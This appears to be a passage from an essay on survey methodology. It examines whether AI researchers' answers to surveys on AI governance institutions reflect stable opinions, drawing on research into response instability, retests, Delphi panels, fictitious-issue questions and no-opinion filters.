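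Converse's own test has the same problem. In Achen's model, someone who switched answers between the first two interviews misreported her view in one of them, with either equally likely. Her second answer therefore doesn't help predict her third, just as if she had flipped a coin. With two options and an even split, the correlation between these answers among switchers would be zero in both models. Converse's questions offered several degrees of agreement, so the models' predictions may not match exactly for his data, but his near-perfect fit is much weaker evidence for coin-flipping than it appears.

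The two models' predictions first differ at the fourth interview. Under Converse's model, the share of respondents who give the same answer every time is 0.40 + 0.60 × 1/8 = 47.5%. Under Achen's, it is *p*⁴ + (1 − *p*)⁴ = 44.5%.

| Answers over four interviews | 40% fixed views, 60% coin-flippers | Everyone has a fixed view, reliability 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Same answer all four times | 47.5% | 44.5% |
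| Three of one, one of the other | 30.0% | 42.0% |
| Two of each | 22.5% | 13.5% |

In a panel of 50 experts, a gap of three percentage points amounts to one or two people. Chance alone would typically move the share by about seven points in either direction. To have an 80% chance of detecting the gap with a standard test, researchers would need about 2,200 experts who completed all four interviews.

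The mixed patterns differ more, because people who answer at random often give each answer twice, while people who occasionally misreport a fixed view usually do so only once. Around 125 experts would be enough to detect the gap between 30% and 42%, but a panel of 50 would miss it more often than not. Even these estimates hold only if the split is exactly even, researchers know the true correlation, and nobody really changes their mind.

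People also drop out between interviews. Hill and Kriesi's *Classification by Opinion-Changing Behavior* uses four interviews with Swiss citizens about policies to reduce pollution. Of the 1,062 people who completed the first two, only 669 (63%) completed all four. If AI experts dropped out at the same rate, a panel would need about 200 people after the second interview to end with 125. Surveys of AI researchers have had response rates of roughly 10%, so this would mean inviting at least 2,000 people.

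Converse's and Achen's models are the two extremes. Experts may fall between them, with some giving their usual answer 95% of the time and others only 60%. For any such mixture with a correlation of 0.4, between 44.5% and 47.5% of experts would give the same answer four times, so the mixture would be even harder to detect.

### Whatever comes to mind

Zaller and Feldman think most people are somewhere in this middle ground. In their theory, people usually hold a mixture of considerations for and against a policy rather than a finished opinion. When an interviewer asks a question, they average the considerations that come to mind at that moment. Which ones come to mind is partly chance, but ones they have thought about recently are more likely to.

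Zaller and Feldman describe a teacher who in one interview strongly favoured more government spending because schools were in crisis. A month later, the same teacher wanted to cut spending because government was too big, and didn't mention schools. Both answers came from real concerns, but a different one was on the teacher's mind each time. The teacher wasn't answering at random and apparently hadn't misunderstood the question.

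To see how common this was, Zaller and Feldman used a 1987 study of 457 Americans interviewed in May, 360 of them again in June. Interviewers asked about job guarantees, government services and aid to black Americans, and had people explain their thoughts in their own words. When people were asked just after answering what had gone through their minds, 36% to 48% showed some sign of conflict, depending on the issue. When they were asked to discuss both sides before answering, about three-quarters did.

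People with conflicting thoughts about an issue were also more likely to change their answer. Among people who explained themselves after answering, those whose remarks all pointed the same way repeated their answer 87 to 96% of the time. Those whose remarks were evenly balanced did so 50 to 59% of the time, which is close to chance. There were only 7 to 11 such people on each issue, however. Some of the agreement between remarks and answers may come from people justifying the answer they had just given. The relationship was weaker, but still present, among people who discussed the issue before answering.

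Converse had considered whether the people who answered as if flipping a coin were in fact evenly divided between the two answers. He called this absurd, since it would mean that everyone was either completely certain or perfectly divided, with nobody leaning 60 to 40 or 70 to 30. His model fitted without such in-between people, so he saw no need for them. But as the example shows, three interviews can't rule them out.

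The theory explains why knowledgeable people tend to give steadier answers. Suppose 80% of an expert's considerations favour a department. If she answers based on the first one that comes to mind, she will choose the department 80% of the time. If three come to mind and she follows the majority, she will choose it about 90% of the time. A computer scientist who has read a great deal about AI but little about institutions may think of only one relevant consideration when asked.

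An expert who answers from one consideration picked at random, when 82% of their considerations favour a department, will give the same pattern of answers as Achen's expert, who has a fixed preference for a department and reports it correctly 82% of the time. No number of interviews could tell the two apart, so researchers would have to change something, such as making the question clearer or reminding people of an argument just before they answer, and see whether the answers change.

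Zaller and Feldman found that signs of conflict within a single interview hardly predicted whether someone would switch answers between interviews. People who switched often saw only one side each time. This makes it hard to identify real opinions by asking experts for their reasons. An expert can give a good reason for choosing a department in June and an equally good reason for choosing a treaty in September.

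Making people think about an issue before answering didn't make their answers steadier from one interview to the next, and people who knew little about politics seemed to become less steady. The theory predicted steadier answers, because thinking first should bring more considerations to mind. The comparison isn't clean, since the two versions of the interview also differed in whether they let people decline to answer. But Zaller and Feldman also cite experiments by the psychologist Timothy Wilson and colleagues, who found that explaining their reasons can make people's stated attitudes a worse guide to their behaviour, especially when they know little about the subject. Wilson attributes this to people focusing on reasons that are easy to put into words and neglecting their feelings. If he is right, asking AI experts to justify their choice of institution may change the choice without making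 it more reliable.

### Too little effort

These theories barely address how hard people try. Krosnick (1999), in *Survey Research*, points out that giving a good answer takes four steps: interpreting the question, searching memory for relevant information, combining that information into a judgment, and matching the judgment to one of the answers on offer. Repeating this for dozens of questions is tiring, so many people settle for an answer that is good enough, which Krosnick calls satisficing. In weak satisficing, they go through all four steps carelessly, while in strong satisficing they skip the memory search and the judgment and pick an answer that looks reasonable, or pick at random.

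Krosnick expects more satisficing when a question is difficult and when the respondent is less able or less motivated to answer it. Ability, as he uses the term, includes intelligence, practice in thinking about the topic, and having judgments ready in advance. A brilliant computer scientist may lack that practice and those judgments when the question is about treaty organisations. Her motivation depends partly on whether she thinks the survey will be useful and how tired she is by the time she reaches the question.

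Someone who satisfices may still have an attitude. Anna has a settled view, but she might tick the first sensible answer because she is late for a meeting. Someone with no attitude may also give the same answer every time. If Carl always ticks the first respectable option and the list stays the same, his answers will be stable, but we will learn nothing from them about what he wants. An unstable answer is therefore a reason to doubt that someone has a fixed view, but a stable answer doesn't prove that she has one.

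Much of the evidence for satisficing comes from experiments that change the order of the answers. People with weaker cognitive skills tend to be more affected by the order, as the theory predicts. But Krosnick mentions that he and Howard Schuman found no larger effect among people who were unsure of their opinions or thought the topic unimportant than among others. If a lack of interest leads to satisficing, the effect should have been larger for them.

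### Preferences that form during the asking

Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and Slovic argue that people often have to construct a specific preference from more basic values. Psychologists have made similar claims about attitudes in general. Zaller and Feldman quote Abraham Tesser, who wrote in 1978 that an attitude at any moment "is the result of a constructive process", and that people can have several attitudes to the same thing. Zaller and Feldman note that we react differently to a new acquaintance depending on whether someone introduces her as a professor or as a mother of four. Timothy Wilson and Sara Hodges went further and described attitudes as temporary, saying that people make them up when they answer, from a large store of conflicting ideas.

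The constructed view overlaps with Zaller and Feldman's theory, but in their theory the mixture of considerations exists before the interview, so a researcher who asked often enough could find out which way someone leans. On the stronger version of the constructed view, the method of asking helps determine what the person prefers, and someone may lean one way under one method and the other way under another. In the 1970s, Lichtenstein and Slovic found that many people chose the safer of two bets but put a higher price on the riskier one. Asking them to choose repeatedly would have produced a very consistent answer, but asking them to price the bets would have produced the opposite one.

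Similarly, an expert who has to choose between a department and a treaty may think about which could start work sooner, and choose the department. If she rates each one separately on how well it would prevent a global catastrophe, she may give the treaty a higher score. Her answers aren't guesses, but they don't show a preference that holds however the question is asked.

### What each theory predicts for a technical expert

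The theories differ on what a machine learning researcher who has never thought about an international AI agency will do if she finds it on a list of answers.

| Theory | What she will do | What would count against the theory |
|---|---|---|
| Converse: fixed views or random answers | Pick at random, and pick again at random next time | People new to the option lean steadily one way, in line with their other views |
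| Achen: vague questions | Report a stable opinion with some error, and less error if the question is more precise | She switches just as often after a precise description of the agency |
| Zaller and Feldman: considerations | Lean one way, but switch when recent news or earlier questions bring something else to mind | Reminders of an argument have no effect, even on people who see both sides |
| Krosnick: effort | Take the first acceptable answer, especially late in a long survey | Her answers are no better when the survey is short and she cares about the result |
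| Constructed preferences | Work out an answer from her values, which may depend on the task | Choosing, ranking and rating all put the institutions in the same order |

Some of these tests are informative only if the predicted effect doesn't appear. For example, if a precise description of the agency made answers steadier, that would fit Achen's theory, but it would also fit Zaller and Feldman's, because the description would put the same considerations in front of everyone. If the description made no difference, that would be evidence against Achen's theory.

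Different theories may be true of different people, or of the same person on different questions. In its pure form, Converse's model seems the least plausible for AI experts, because even those who know nothing about treaties have plenty of thoughts about companies and governments. Hill and Kriesi's Swiss results favour a version of Zaller and Feldman's theory over Achen's, although the respondents were ordinary citizens answering questions about cars and pollution.

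### General values as anchors

An answer about an unfamiliar institution can be stable if it rests on a more general attitude. A researcher who trusts international bodies may favour an international AI agency the first time she hears of it, and favour it again three months later for the same reason. Like Ben, she has formed a judgment on the spot, but it is likely to last.

Converse's own data offer some support for this. Americans' loyalty to a party was far more stable than their views on any policy, and he expected feelings about "big business" to be fairly stable too. He thought people couldn't apply such feelings to the power and housing question because it didn't make clear who would gain. Zaller later wrote that his own book on public opinion had neglected feelings that political leaders do little to shape, such as fear of communism and hatred of taxes. AI researchers seem to have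 feelings of this kind too. In the survey by Zhang and colleagues, researchers' trust in the Chinese government depended heavily on whether they had studied in China or the United States.

But an anchor only helps when it favours one option over the others. Trust in international bodies can settle an expert's choice between a federal department and a treaty organisation, but not between a treaty organisation and an international research laboratory, or between a new federal agency and an existing one. Her anchors may also conflict, for example if she trusts the United Nations but thinks that large bureaucracies can't keep up with technology. Zaller and Feldman's theory would then apply, and her answer would depend on which thought came to mind first.

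Anchors can also make mistaken answers stable. Smith expected even people who mistook the Monetary Control Act for an anti-inflation measure to answer somewhat consistently over time, since the same value would lead them to the same wrong assumption. Similarly, an AI researcher might support an international agency in every interview because she assumes it could inspect companies' data centres. If the proposed agency could only publish reports, her steady support would show that she wants inspections and trusts an international body to do them, but not that she wants this agency.

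## What happens when the same people are asked again

Researchers have resurveyed ordinary citizens on the same policy questions since the 1950s and politicians since the 1970s. There is much less evidence on AI experts. Some researchers who resurveyed them showed them new information before asking again, which makes the second answers harder to interpret.

### The same questions two years later

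On a typical question in the interviews that Converse (1964) analysed, about 13 out of 20 Americans took the same side again two years later. If they had flipped coins, 10 out of 20 would have done so. Smith puts the correlations between answers two years apart at 0.3 to 0.5. Party identification is far steadier, with a correlation of typically 0.75 to 0.85 between one interview and the next in the American election panels (Freeder, Lenz and Turney 2019, *The Importance of Knowing "What Goes with What"*).

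The totals don't show all this switching. Smith points out that the overall percentages hardly moved, so almost equal numbers of people must have switched in each direction.

The same could happen in a survey of AI experts. Suppose Generation Lab had polled its 213 professors again, and half had settled views while the other half picked at random in proportion to the published shares. The second table would look much like the first, with about 37% choosing a department and about 22% a global body. But only about 62% of the professors would have given the same answer both times, including the roughly 24% of guessers who repeated theirs by luck. So two polls with the same result don't show that the respondents hold the views in the table.

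In Converse's panel, people changed their answers least on school desegregation and fair treatment for black Americans in jobs and housing, and most on foreign aid and the role of private business in housing and electric power. He thought people answer more steadily when a policy clearly helps or hurts a group they can picture, and less steadily as the subject becomes more remote from their lives. A treaty organisation for AI is very remote for most of the public. AI researchers can more easily picture who would be affected, since inspectors might examine their own models. But the choice between a treaty organisation and a federal department is about how to carry out a policy, and Converse's respondents were especially unsteady on such questions.

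Low correlations don't by themselves prove that answers were unreliable, because people can change their minds in two years. Alwin and Krosnick (1991), in *The Reliability of Survey Attitude Measurement*, therefore used panels with three interviews to estimate the reliability of 96 attitude questions. A third interview helps because random error lowers the correlation between any two interviews equally, however far apart they are, while real changes of mind add up over time. If reliability is the same in each interview and the errors are independent, a common formula is:

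reliability = (correlation of 1st and 2nd × correlation of 2nd and 3rd) ÷ correlation of 1st and 3rd

If all three correlations are 0.4, reliability is also 0.4, and there is no sign of real change. If the correlation between the first and third interviews is only 0.32 and the other two are still 0.4, reliability is 0.5, and real change explains the rest of the instability. Converse's data look like the first case, because his correlations were no weaker when the interviews were further apart.

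Freeder and colleagues avoid models of this kind because these models treat all randomness as measurement error, including guesses by people with no opinion.

### Asking several questions instead of one

If a single answer contains a lot of random error, the average of several should contain less. In *The Strength of Issues*, Ansolabehere, Rodden and Snyder (2008) combined answers to several questions on each broad policy area and argued that most people have stable opinions, at least about the area as a whole.

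Freeder and colleagues found the same pattern in American and British panels. The correlation between interviews averaged 0.45 for a single question and 0.62 for a scale made from four. If the four questions had all measured one unchanging opinion with independent errors, the scale's correlation would have been 4 × 0.45 ÷ (1 + 3 × 0.45), or about 0.77. The questions probably measured partly different opinions, and some may have changed between interviews.

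Freeder and colleagues accept that averaging makes answers steadier but dispute what this proves, because averaging reduces random noise whatever its source. An ambivalent expert might support any given regulation 70% of the time. Averaged over ten questions, she will look like a fairly steady supporter, and so will an expert who firmly supports regulation but misreads some of the questions.

In surveys on AI governance, averaging answers would help most in measuring broad attitudes. A respondent who supports licences, audits and a new agency in June will probably support most of them in September, even if she changes one answer. Her average would show a stable leaning towards regulation, but not which body she wants to regulate. To measure that more reliably, researchers would have to ask several questions about the same choice, such as whether a department or a treaty organisation should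 license models, inspect companies and set technical standards.

### Knowing which positions go together

Freeder and colleagues argue that stable opinions depend on knowing "what goes with what", which in politics means knowing which positions liberals and conservatives usually hold. They measured this knowledge with surveys that had asked people where the parties or candidates stood on each issue. Respondents passed if they put the more liberal party or candidate in the more liberal position in both interviews.

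The correlation between interviews averaged 0.82 among people who got all four issues right but only 0.34 among those who got all four wrong, even though the researchers had already combined their answers to four questions. The gap between the fifths with the most and least general political knowledge was smaller, at about 0.3. If vague questions were the main cause of unstable answers, they should have affected people who got the issues right as well as those who got them wrong. Freeder and colleagues conclude that most of the instability is in the opinions themselves, and that only about 20 to 40% of Americans hold stable views on many policy issues.

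People who are attentive or well informed in general might both know where the parties stand and give stable answers. To check this, Freeder and colleagues compared each person's answers across issues. A person was about 12 percentage points more likely to stay on one side of an issue if she knew where the parties stood on it. Her general attentiveness can't explain that, but her interest in the particular issue might, since people who care about abortion are likely to find out which party agrees with them. The researchers say they don't know whether the knowledge or the stable opinion comes first.

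They also found that people who knew the parties' positions had stable views mainly when they agreed with their own party. Some of these people may have worked out their opinion long ago. Others may have no opinion of their own and give the same answer each time by recalling their party's position.

*Static Stability and Evolving Constraint* is more favourable to the public. It analyses panels from the 1970s, 1990s and 2010s, separating opinions from measurement error, and finds "a surprising degree of preference stability" in all three periods. The two sets of results may be compatible, because if correcting for error also removes the random answers of people who have no opinion, what remains will look stable.

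The professors who chose an institution for AI in 2023 had far fewer cues to guide them than a voter answering a question about taxes. A Democrat who is unsure about a tax can recall what Democrats usually say, but probably few of the professors could have said which party, if either, favoured a "Department of AI" over a treaty organisation. Researchers who worry about extinction and those who worry about present harms form loose camps, but neither camp had an obvious position on this choice.

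The time between interviews matters too. In a panel that Freeder and colleagues ran, with less than four months between interviews, answers were much steadier than in most of the other panels. A high correlation between AI researchers' answers a few weeks apart would be weaker evidence of real opinions than the same correlation after two years.

### Politicians and party officials

Politicians give much steadier answers than the public. Robert Putnam, Robert Leonardi and Raffaella Nanetti reported in *Attitude Stability among Italian Elites* (1979) that regional politicians mostly kept their views between interviews in 1970 and 1976. M. Kent Jennings (1992) compared American party elites with ordinary citizens, and Converse and Roy Pierce (1986) made a similar comparison in France. Freeder and colleagues cite both comparisons as evidence that elites' answers to identical questions are much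 more stable than the public's.

Because elites and the public answered identical questions, vague wording can't easily explain why only the public's answers changed so much. Smith notes that Converse's earlier American comparison often used different questions for elites, but in the French panel both groups answered some of the same ones.

People who know a subject can therefore give stable answers to policy questions about it. But stable answers from politicians are poor evidence that computer scientists' answers would be stable too. A politician has to state her position on taxes or housing repeatedly in speeches and votes, and colleagues and journalists will notice if she contradicts herself. Her party also gives her positions on subjects she has never thought about. Many people go into politics because they already have strong opinions on policy. None of this applies to a typical professor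 of computer science who gets an email asking whether a department or a treaty organisation should regulate AI.

Alwin and Krosnick found that people with less schooling were among those who gave the least reliable answers. AI researchers have spent longer in education than the general public, so if they follow this pattern, their answers should be steadier. But schooling may matter partly because educated people tend to know more about politics, which a doctorate in machine learning doesn't teach.

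AI governance specialists seem closer to politicians, because people who draft policy proposals for a living have had to defend a position on licensing or treaties, perhaps in front of people who disagreed. A sensible guess is that their answers on the choice of institution would be nearly as stable as politicians' answers, while those of most machine learning researchers would be somewhere between politicians' and the public's.

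### AI researchers asked twice

At least one team has surveyed AI researchers a second time. In 2019, Baobao Zhang and her colleagues went back to people who had taken part in a well-known 2016 survey on the future of AI, and published the results in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022). As a group, these researchers had first given a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2062, but three years later they gave the same chance by 2076. The difference was not statistically significant, probably because so few people took part both times.

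Both forecasts are long out of date. Comparing them is also a weak test for manufactured opinions, because they are figures for the whole group and don't show whether individuals changed their answers. People should also change their forecasts when the evidence changes, and researchers had learned a good deal about AI by 2019. Respondents would have less reason to change their preference between a department and a treaty organisation over the same three years, unless governments had tried one of them.

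None of the governance surveys compared the same AI experts' choice of institution at two times, so nobody knows how many of the 37% who chose a department would choose it again. In every study where a second interview touched on governance, the experts had received something to think about in between.

### Asking again after a weekend of discussion

The political scientist James Fishkin proposed the deliberative poll in 1988 to find out what the public would think if people had time and good information. Researchers survey a random sample, then invite the respondents to a weekend event. Participants read briefing material, discuss the subject in small groups with a moderator, and question experts and politicians from different sides. At the end they answer the same questions again.

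Opinions often change a lot. At a 1994 British event on crime with about 300 participants, the share who thought that sending more offenders to prison was an effective way to fight crime fell from 57% to 38%. In 2019, Fishkin and his colleagues brought more than 500 American voters together near Dallas. The share of Republican participants who wanted undocumented immigrants to return home before applying to live in the United States fell from 79% before the event to 40% afterwards.

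Critics object that the organisers choose the briefing material and the speakers, and that even a careful attempt at balance involves deciding which arguments are worth hearing. They add that people who give up a weekend to discuss policy may be unusually open to changing their minds. Participants may also sense what a thoughtful citizen is supposed to conclude, or go along with confident members of their group. In 2019, Fishkin's team had a comparison group that answered both surveys without attending, which helps to rule out the effect of news or being asked twice. But the comparison can't show whether participants changed their views because of the arguments or the people around them.

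The larger problem is that a deliberative poll and a retest measure different things. A deliberative poll estimates what people would think under good conditions, and uses the first survey only as a baseline. Many of the Britons who stopped favoring prison presumably had a real opinion about it before the event.

The choice of briefing material would matter a great deal for AI experts. Most of Field's short readings were about the dangers of AI, but computer scientists probably need more help with what an agency can legally demand from a company or how inspectors enforce a treaty. A weekend on those subjects might change many of their answers, and the new answers would deserve more weight as advice. They still wouldn't show what computer scientists in general think, because the others would not have attended.

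### Experts who see one another's answers

A Delphi study is a cheaper way to expose experts to other people's reasoning. Researchers question a panel in several rounds and show everyone an anonymous summary of the answers between rounds. Participants can then revise their answers. Traditionally, the aim is to reach agreement.

Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues ran a two-round Delphi survey on European AI governance in 2024 (*Governing rapid technological change*, 2025). They invited 203 experts, and 29 responded, mostly policymakers, academics and staff of think tanks and other non-profits. The respondents knew about institutions, so their views on that subject are more informative than those of most computer scientists.

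But the study was not a retest, since only 12 people took part in both rounds and the second round had new questions. The researchers told the experts about some general findings from the first round but did not ask them to reconsider their answers, because the aim was to get a wide range of views rather than a consensus.

In the first round, 86% thought it desirable to have strong global governance of AI through treaties or international bodies by the end of the decade, but only 28% thought it likely. In the second round, Ojanen and colleagues asked how important particular forums could be for global cooperation. About 58% rated international agreements and treaties as important and 26% rated them as unimportant, while cooperation through the United Nations scored considerably lower. These results don't show that support fell, because the respondents were partly different people and it is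 much easier to call something desirable than important. Most of the experts liked the idea of global governance, but they agreed much less about which arrangement would deliver it.

Opposition to self-regulation was much clearer, with 80% disagreeing that the EU should continue to rely on it. In support, one expert wrote that companies in the UK had broken promises to let the government test their models early. But only one person from industry took part in that round, so the figure is weak evidence of what companies think.

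The experts also had trouble ranking options in the first round, saying that many seemed equally important, and Ojanen and colleagues dropped ranking questions from the second. Several had written that citizen participation in AI governance was important, yet it came last when they had to rank it against other priorities. Ojanen and colleagues suspect that doubts about feasibility explain the difference. If policy specialists struggled to rank options, a computer scientist who picks one institution from a list of seven may also rate another almost as highly.

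Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) used the traditional design in a larger study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They recruited 272 experts from 37 countries for three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 completed all three. The experts rated 24 AI risks and judged who was responsible for dealing with each one. After each round, they saw charts of everyone's ratings and the anonymous reasons people had given.

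For nearly all the risks, the experts assigned high responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to "governance actors". These ratings don't show which institution the experts would choose, because Saeri and colleagues put governments, regulators and standards bodies in one category. An expert who wants a UN agency and an expert who wants a national regulator could both give that category the top rating. The researchers also defined responsibility as a mixture of obligation, capability and influence over the harm, so a high rating could mean that governments ought to act or merely that they are able to.

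The experts agreed most when ratings were extreme. When they rated who is vulnerable to each risk, the researchers found consensus for 81% of the combinations with a median of 5, the top of the scale, but for only 14% of those rated "moderately vulnerable". Part of this gap comes from the definition of consensus, which required more than 60% of experts to choose the median rating. A median of 5 means that at least half the experts chose 5, while far fewer may have chosen 3 when the median is 3. The researchers applied the same rule to responsibility, so it may also have inflated the apparent agreement on who is primarily responsible.

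### Learning, conformity and a changed mind

Suppose an expert first gives governments a 2 for responsibility. In the next round she sees that most of the others gave a 5, and reads that only a government can force a company to hand over information. She changes her rating to 4. The new rating doesn't show whether she learned something or just didn't want to be the odd one out.

Saeri and colleagues write that the Delphi method reduces conformity and the influence of status. Anonymity helps, since nobody has to contradict a famous professor. But people who see a chart of where the majority stands can still conclude that they must have missed something. This is often reasonable. If 50 specialists disagree with a computer scientist about what treaties can achieve, she has good reason to doubt herself even before hearing their arguments. If she then changes her answer, the new one would rest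 on trust in the group, and the group would contain fewer independent opinions than members.

The final round of a Delphi survey can also show more agreement than the first without anyone changing their mind. In the risk study, 58 people left before the end. If those who disagree with the majority are more likely to drop out, the remaining panel will look more united. Someone who gave an unusually low rating partly by chance will also tend to give a more typical one in the next round, whatever the others said. Researchers who follow only the outliers may mistake this change for persuasion.

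To save the experts time, Saeri and colleagues pre-filled the later rounds with each person's earlier answers. An unchanged rating may therefore reflect a settled view, or the expert may have scrolled past it. Unless people have to answer from scratch, asking them again doesn't test whether they would give the same answer.

Changing an answer after learning something is different from changing it for no reason. A professor who favours a treaty organisation because AI is a global problem may switch to a national agency when she learns that treaties bind only the states that join. She still cares about the same things, and her first answer followed from what she believed at the time.

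The totals can't show how common such people are. Imagine that 100 experts split evenly between a department and a treaty organisation, read a briefing, and then choose the department by 70 to 30. If their first answers were pure guesses, those answers shouldn't predict the second ones, so about 35 of the 50 experts on each side would choose the department after the briefing. If the first answers reflected real leanings, the department might keep 45 of its original 50 supporters and gain 25 from the other side. The total is 70 in both cases. To tell the cases apart, researchers have to publish how each group moved. They also need a comparison group that answers twice without reading the briefing, because some people will switch anyway.

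## What happens when people may say they have no opinion

Interviewing the same experts twice takes months, and many of them drop out. Researchers can catch some manufactured opinions in a single interview by asking about a made-up law, which survey researchers call a fictitious issue. Nobody can hold an attitude towards a law that doesn't exist, so an answer for or against it must come from the question itself. Researchers have tried this mostly on the American and British public, and none of the AI expert surveys described so far reports including an invented agency or treaty.

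### Opinions on laws that do not exist

The best-known example is also the worst documented. In March 1947, the marketing researcher Sam Gill reported in the magazine *Tide* that he had asked Americans about the Metallic Metals Act, which he had invented. They could call it a good move for the United States, a good thing for individual states to decide on, all right for foreign countries only, or worthless. According to Gill, 70% gave an opinion, but he did not report how many people he had asked, who they were, or how hard the interviewers had pressed them. Schuman and Presser later looked for records of the survey, found none, and concluded that it was an anecdote rather than a study.

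*Pseudo-Opinions on Public Affairs* (Bishop and colleagues, 1980) reports a 1978 experiment that asked people whether they agreed that "the 1975 Public Affairs Act should be repealed". No such law existed, but about a third of those asked directly gave an opinion. A random part of the sample first got a filter question that let them say they had no opinion, and only about one in ten of them agreed or disagreed. The same researchers got similar results with other issues in *Opinions on Fictitious Issues* (1986).

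Schuman and Presser asked about two real bills that hardly anyone could have heard of, one on monetary control and one on agricultural trade. *Fictitious issues revisited* (Sturgis and Smith, 2010) reports that they too found about a third of people gave an opinion when there was no filter, while about one in ten said they had an opinion and gave it when there was a filter. The filter therefore removed about 70% of these opinions, which few people could have held before the interview.

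The share of people who give an opinion also depends on the cues in the question. Brookings' *The Obamacare repeal and the illusion of public opinion* (2017) recounts that when the *Washington Post* told people in 1995 that President Clinton wanted to repeal the Public Affairs Act, 43% gave an opinion. In a later British survey by YouGov, only 18% gave a view on the Act when the question mentioned no politicians. Jones notes in *Should the Public Affairs Act 1975 be repealed?* that men were twice as likely as women to offer one.

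### A wrong guess about what the question means

Converse's coin-flippers can't explain these results very well. In the original Cincinnati survey, people with an opinion on the Public Affairs Act split about evenly, which is what coin-flipping would produce. But when the *Washington Post* mentioned Clinton, Democrats tended to agree with repealing the Act and Republicans to disagree. The British survey shows the same thing in more detail, though the groups were small:

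| What YouGov told Labour voters | For repeal | Against repeal | Any opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about parties | 12% | 11% | 23% |
| Some Conservative politicians want repeal | 10% | 24% | 34% |
| Some Labour politicians want repeal | 19% | 4% | 23% |

Without a party to guide them, these voters seemed to guess at random. When they heard that Labour politicians wanted repeal, no more of them gave an opinion than before, but most of those who did now agreed with their party.

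Schuman and Presser thought that people make "an educated (though wrong) guess" about what an unfamiliar bill would do, then give a sensible answer about the bill they have imagined. They found that answers about the obscure bills correlated with people's confidence in the government. Some respondents' remarks during the interview showed that they took the question to be about a real problem, such as inflation.

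People can reasonably guess what a question means, because few surveys include things that don't exist. In 2016 Chapman University asked Americans about several conspiracy theories, including one the researchers had invented, a government cover-up of a crash in North Dakota. A third of respondents endorsed it, more than the 24% who thought the government was hiding the truth about the moon landing. As Slate Star Codex's *Bush Did North Dakota* (2020) points out, the survey offered only degrees of agreement and disagreement, with no "don't know". Someone who has never heard of the crash but thinks that governments often hide things might sensibly lean towards agreeing. It would be a mistake to report her answer as a belief about North Dakota, because it reflects her general suspicion of the government.

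Sturgis and Smith accept that people answer in this way, but they don't think it makes the answers trustworthy. People still give opinions on policies that they cannot know anything about, and some presumably do the same when the policy is real. Both points seem right. Most people with a view on the Public Affairs Act resemble Ben in the earlier example, who works out an answer from his general values, more than Carl, who picks one at random. But Ben knew roughly what a government department was, while these respondents applied their values to something they had imagined.

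AI experts could easily do this with a real institutional option. For example, a researcher might support an international agency because she assumes it could inspect data centres. She may be more likely to assume this if the list of answers makes her think that someone has worked out how each option would operate, just as people assumed that Congress had passed the Public Affairs Act.

### Why experts may find it harder to say "don't know"

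Studies of fictitious issues give mixed evidence on whether we should expect experts to be better than other people at admitting what they don't know. In the American studies, people with less education were more likely to give an opinion on an invented or obscure law, but only when there was no filter. Sturgis and Smith tested the British public with a survey that aimed to interview ten people in each of 210 parliamentary constituencies. They used no filter and offered answers from "strongly support" to "strongly oppose", with a neutral option in the middle, because they thought most attitude questions now look like this.

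They found that people who knew more about politics were less likely to give an opinion on a fictitious issue, but people who called themselves interested in politics were more likely to, and interest had the stronger effect. They had expected this because people who think of themselves as interested may feel they ought to have a view. The order of the questions supports that explanation. Interest made more difference when people were asked about it before the fictitious issue, presumably because they then wanted to live up to their answer.

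In *When Knowledge Knows No Bounds*, Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning (2015) asked people to rate their knowledge of personal finance and then their familiarity with 15 financial terms. Twelve of the terms were real, such as "inflation", and three were invented ("pre-rated stocks", "fixed-rate deduction" and "annualized credit"). People who thought they knew a lot about finance were more likely to say they knew the invented terms, regardless of how much they actually knew. Claiming to know something that doesn't exist is called overclaiming.

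Some people may give themselves high ratings for everything, so this correlation alone doesn't show that feeling like an expert causes overclaiming. Atir and colleagues therefore gave some people an easy geography quiz, which made them feel more knowledgeable about geography than people who had taken a hard quiz or none. The easy quiz also made them more likely to claim that they knew places that don't exist. In a separate experiment, the researchers warned people that some terms were fake. Those who saw themselves as experts still overclaimed more, so they probably weren't just trying to impress the researchers.

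A survey of computer science professors resembles the easy quiz if its invitation says "we are asking you because you are an expert on AI", because this reminds them of their expertise just before they choose between a department and a treaty organisation. It may also make them feel obliged to give an opinion, like the Britons who had just said they were interested in politics.

But the same research gives a reason to think that this effect could be small. Atir and colleagues found that overclaiming was specific to a subject: people who thought they knew biology overclaimed about biology. If a professor regards the choice of institution as part of AI, her confidence in her own field may carry over to it. But her expertise in computing shouldn't tempt her to bluff if she regards it as a question about law or politics, and she may welcome the chance to say she doesn't know. Nobody appears to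 have tested which view is more common. The participants in these experiments also weren't selected as experts, and they were claiming to recognise terms, not choosing a policy.

Some experts admit ignorance on matters close to their own work. About a quarter of the governance specialists surveyed by Schuett and colleagues did so on enterprise risk management.

### Filter questions and no-opinion options

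On real issues, researchers can either first ask whether respondents have an opinion (a filter question) or include "don't know" in the list of answers. A filter makes declining seem more normal than a "don't know" option does, and respondents learn that saying no lets them skip the next question.

In 1974 Schuman and Presser asked Americans whether Soviet leaders were basically trying to get along with America. Without a filter, about 15% volunteered that they didn't know, while about 38% said they had no opinion when there was a filter. In their other experiments on real issues, filters typically raised the share without an opinion by 20 to 25 percentage points. Offering "don't know" as one of the answers usually has a smaller effect than a filter, but the effect can also be large, as it was for the liberal–conservative scale in the General Social Survey.

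| Question | Way to decline | No opinion without it | No opinion with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 Public Affairs Act (fictitious) | Filter question | About two-thirds | About 90% |
| Soviet leaders trying to get along with America | Filter question | 15% | 38% |
| Own place on a liberal–conservative scale | Option that the interviewer mentions | 5% | 22% |

The wording of a filter also affects who answers. A person who has an opinion on an international AI agency may still say no if the filter asks whether she has thought much about it. Hippler and Schwarz (1989), in *No-Opinion Filters*, found that a strongly worded filter led people to expect difficult questions, which discouraged some of them from answering. A modest computer scientist might therefore decline a question that an overconfident one would answer, leaving a sample that is more confident but not necessarily better informed.

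Filters change the number of opinions more than they change the balance between them. Among people who gave an opinion about Soviet leaders, 59% agreed with the statement when there was no filter and 63% agreed when there was one. If a filter had the same effect on the professors in the 2023 Axios survey, a department would probably still have come first, but the headline figure of 37% would have been lower.

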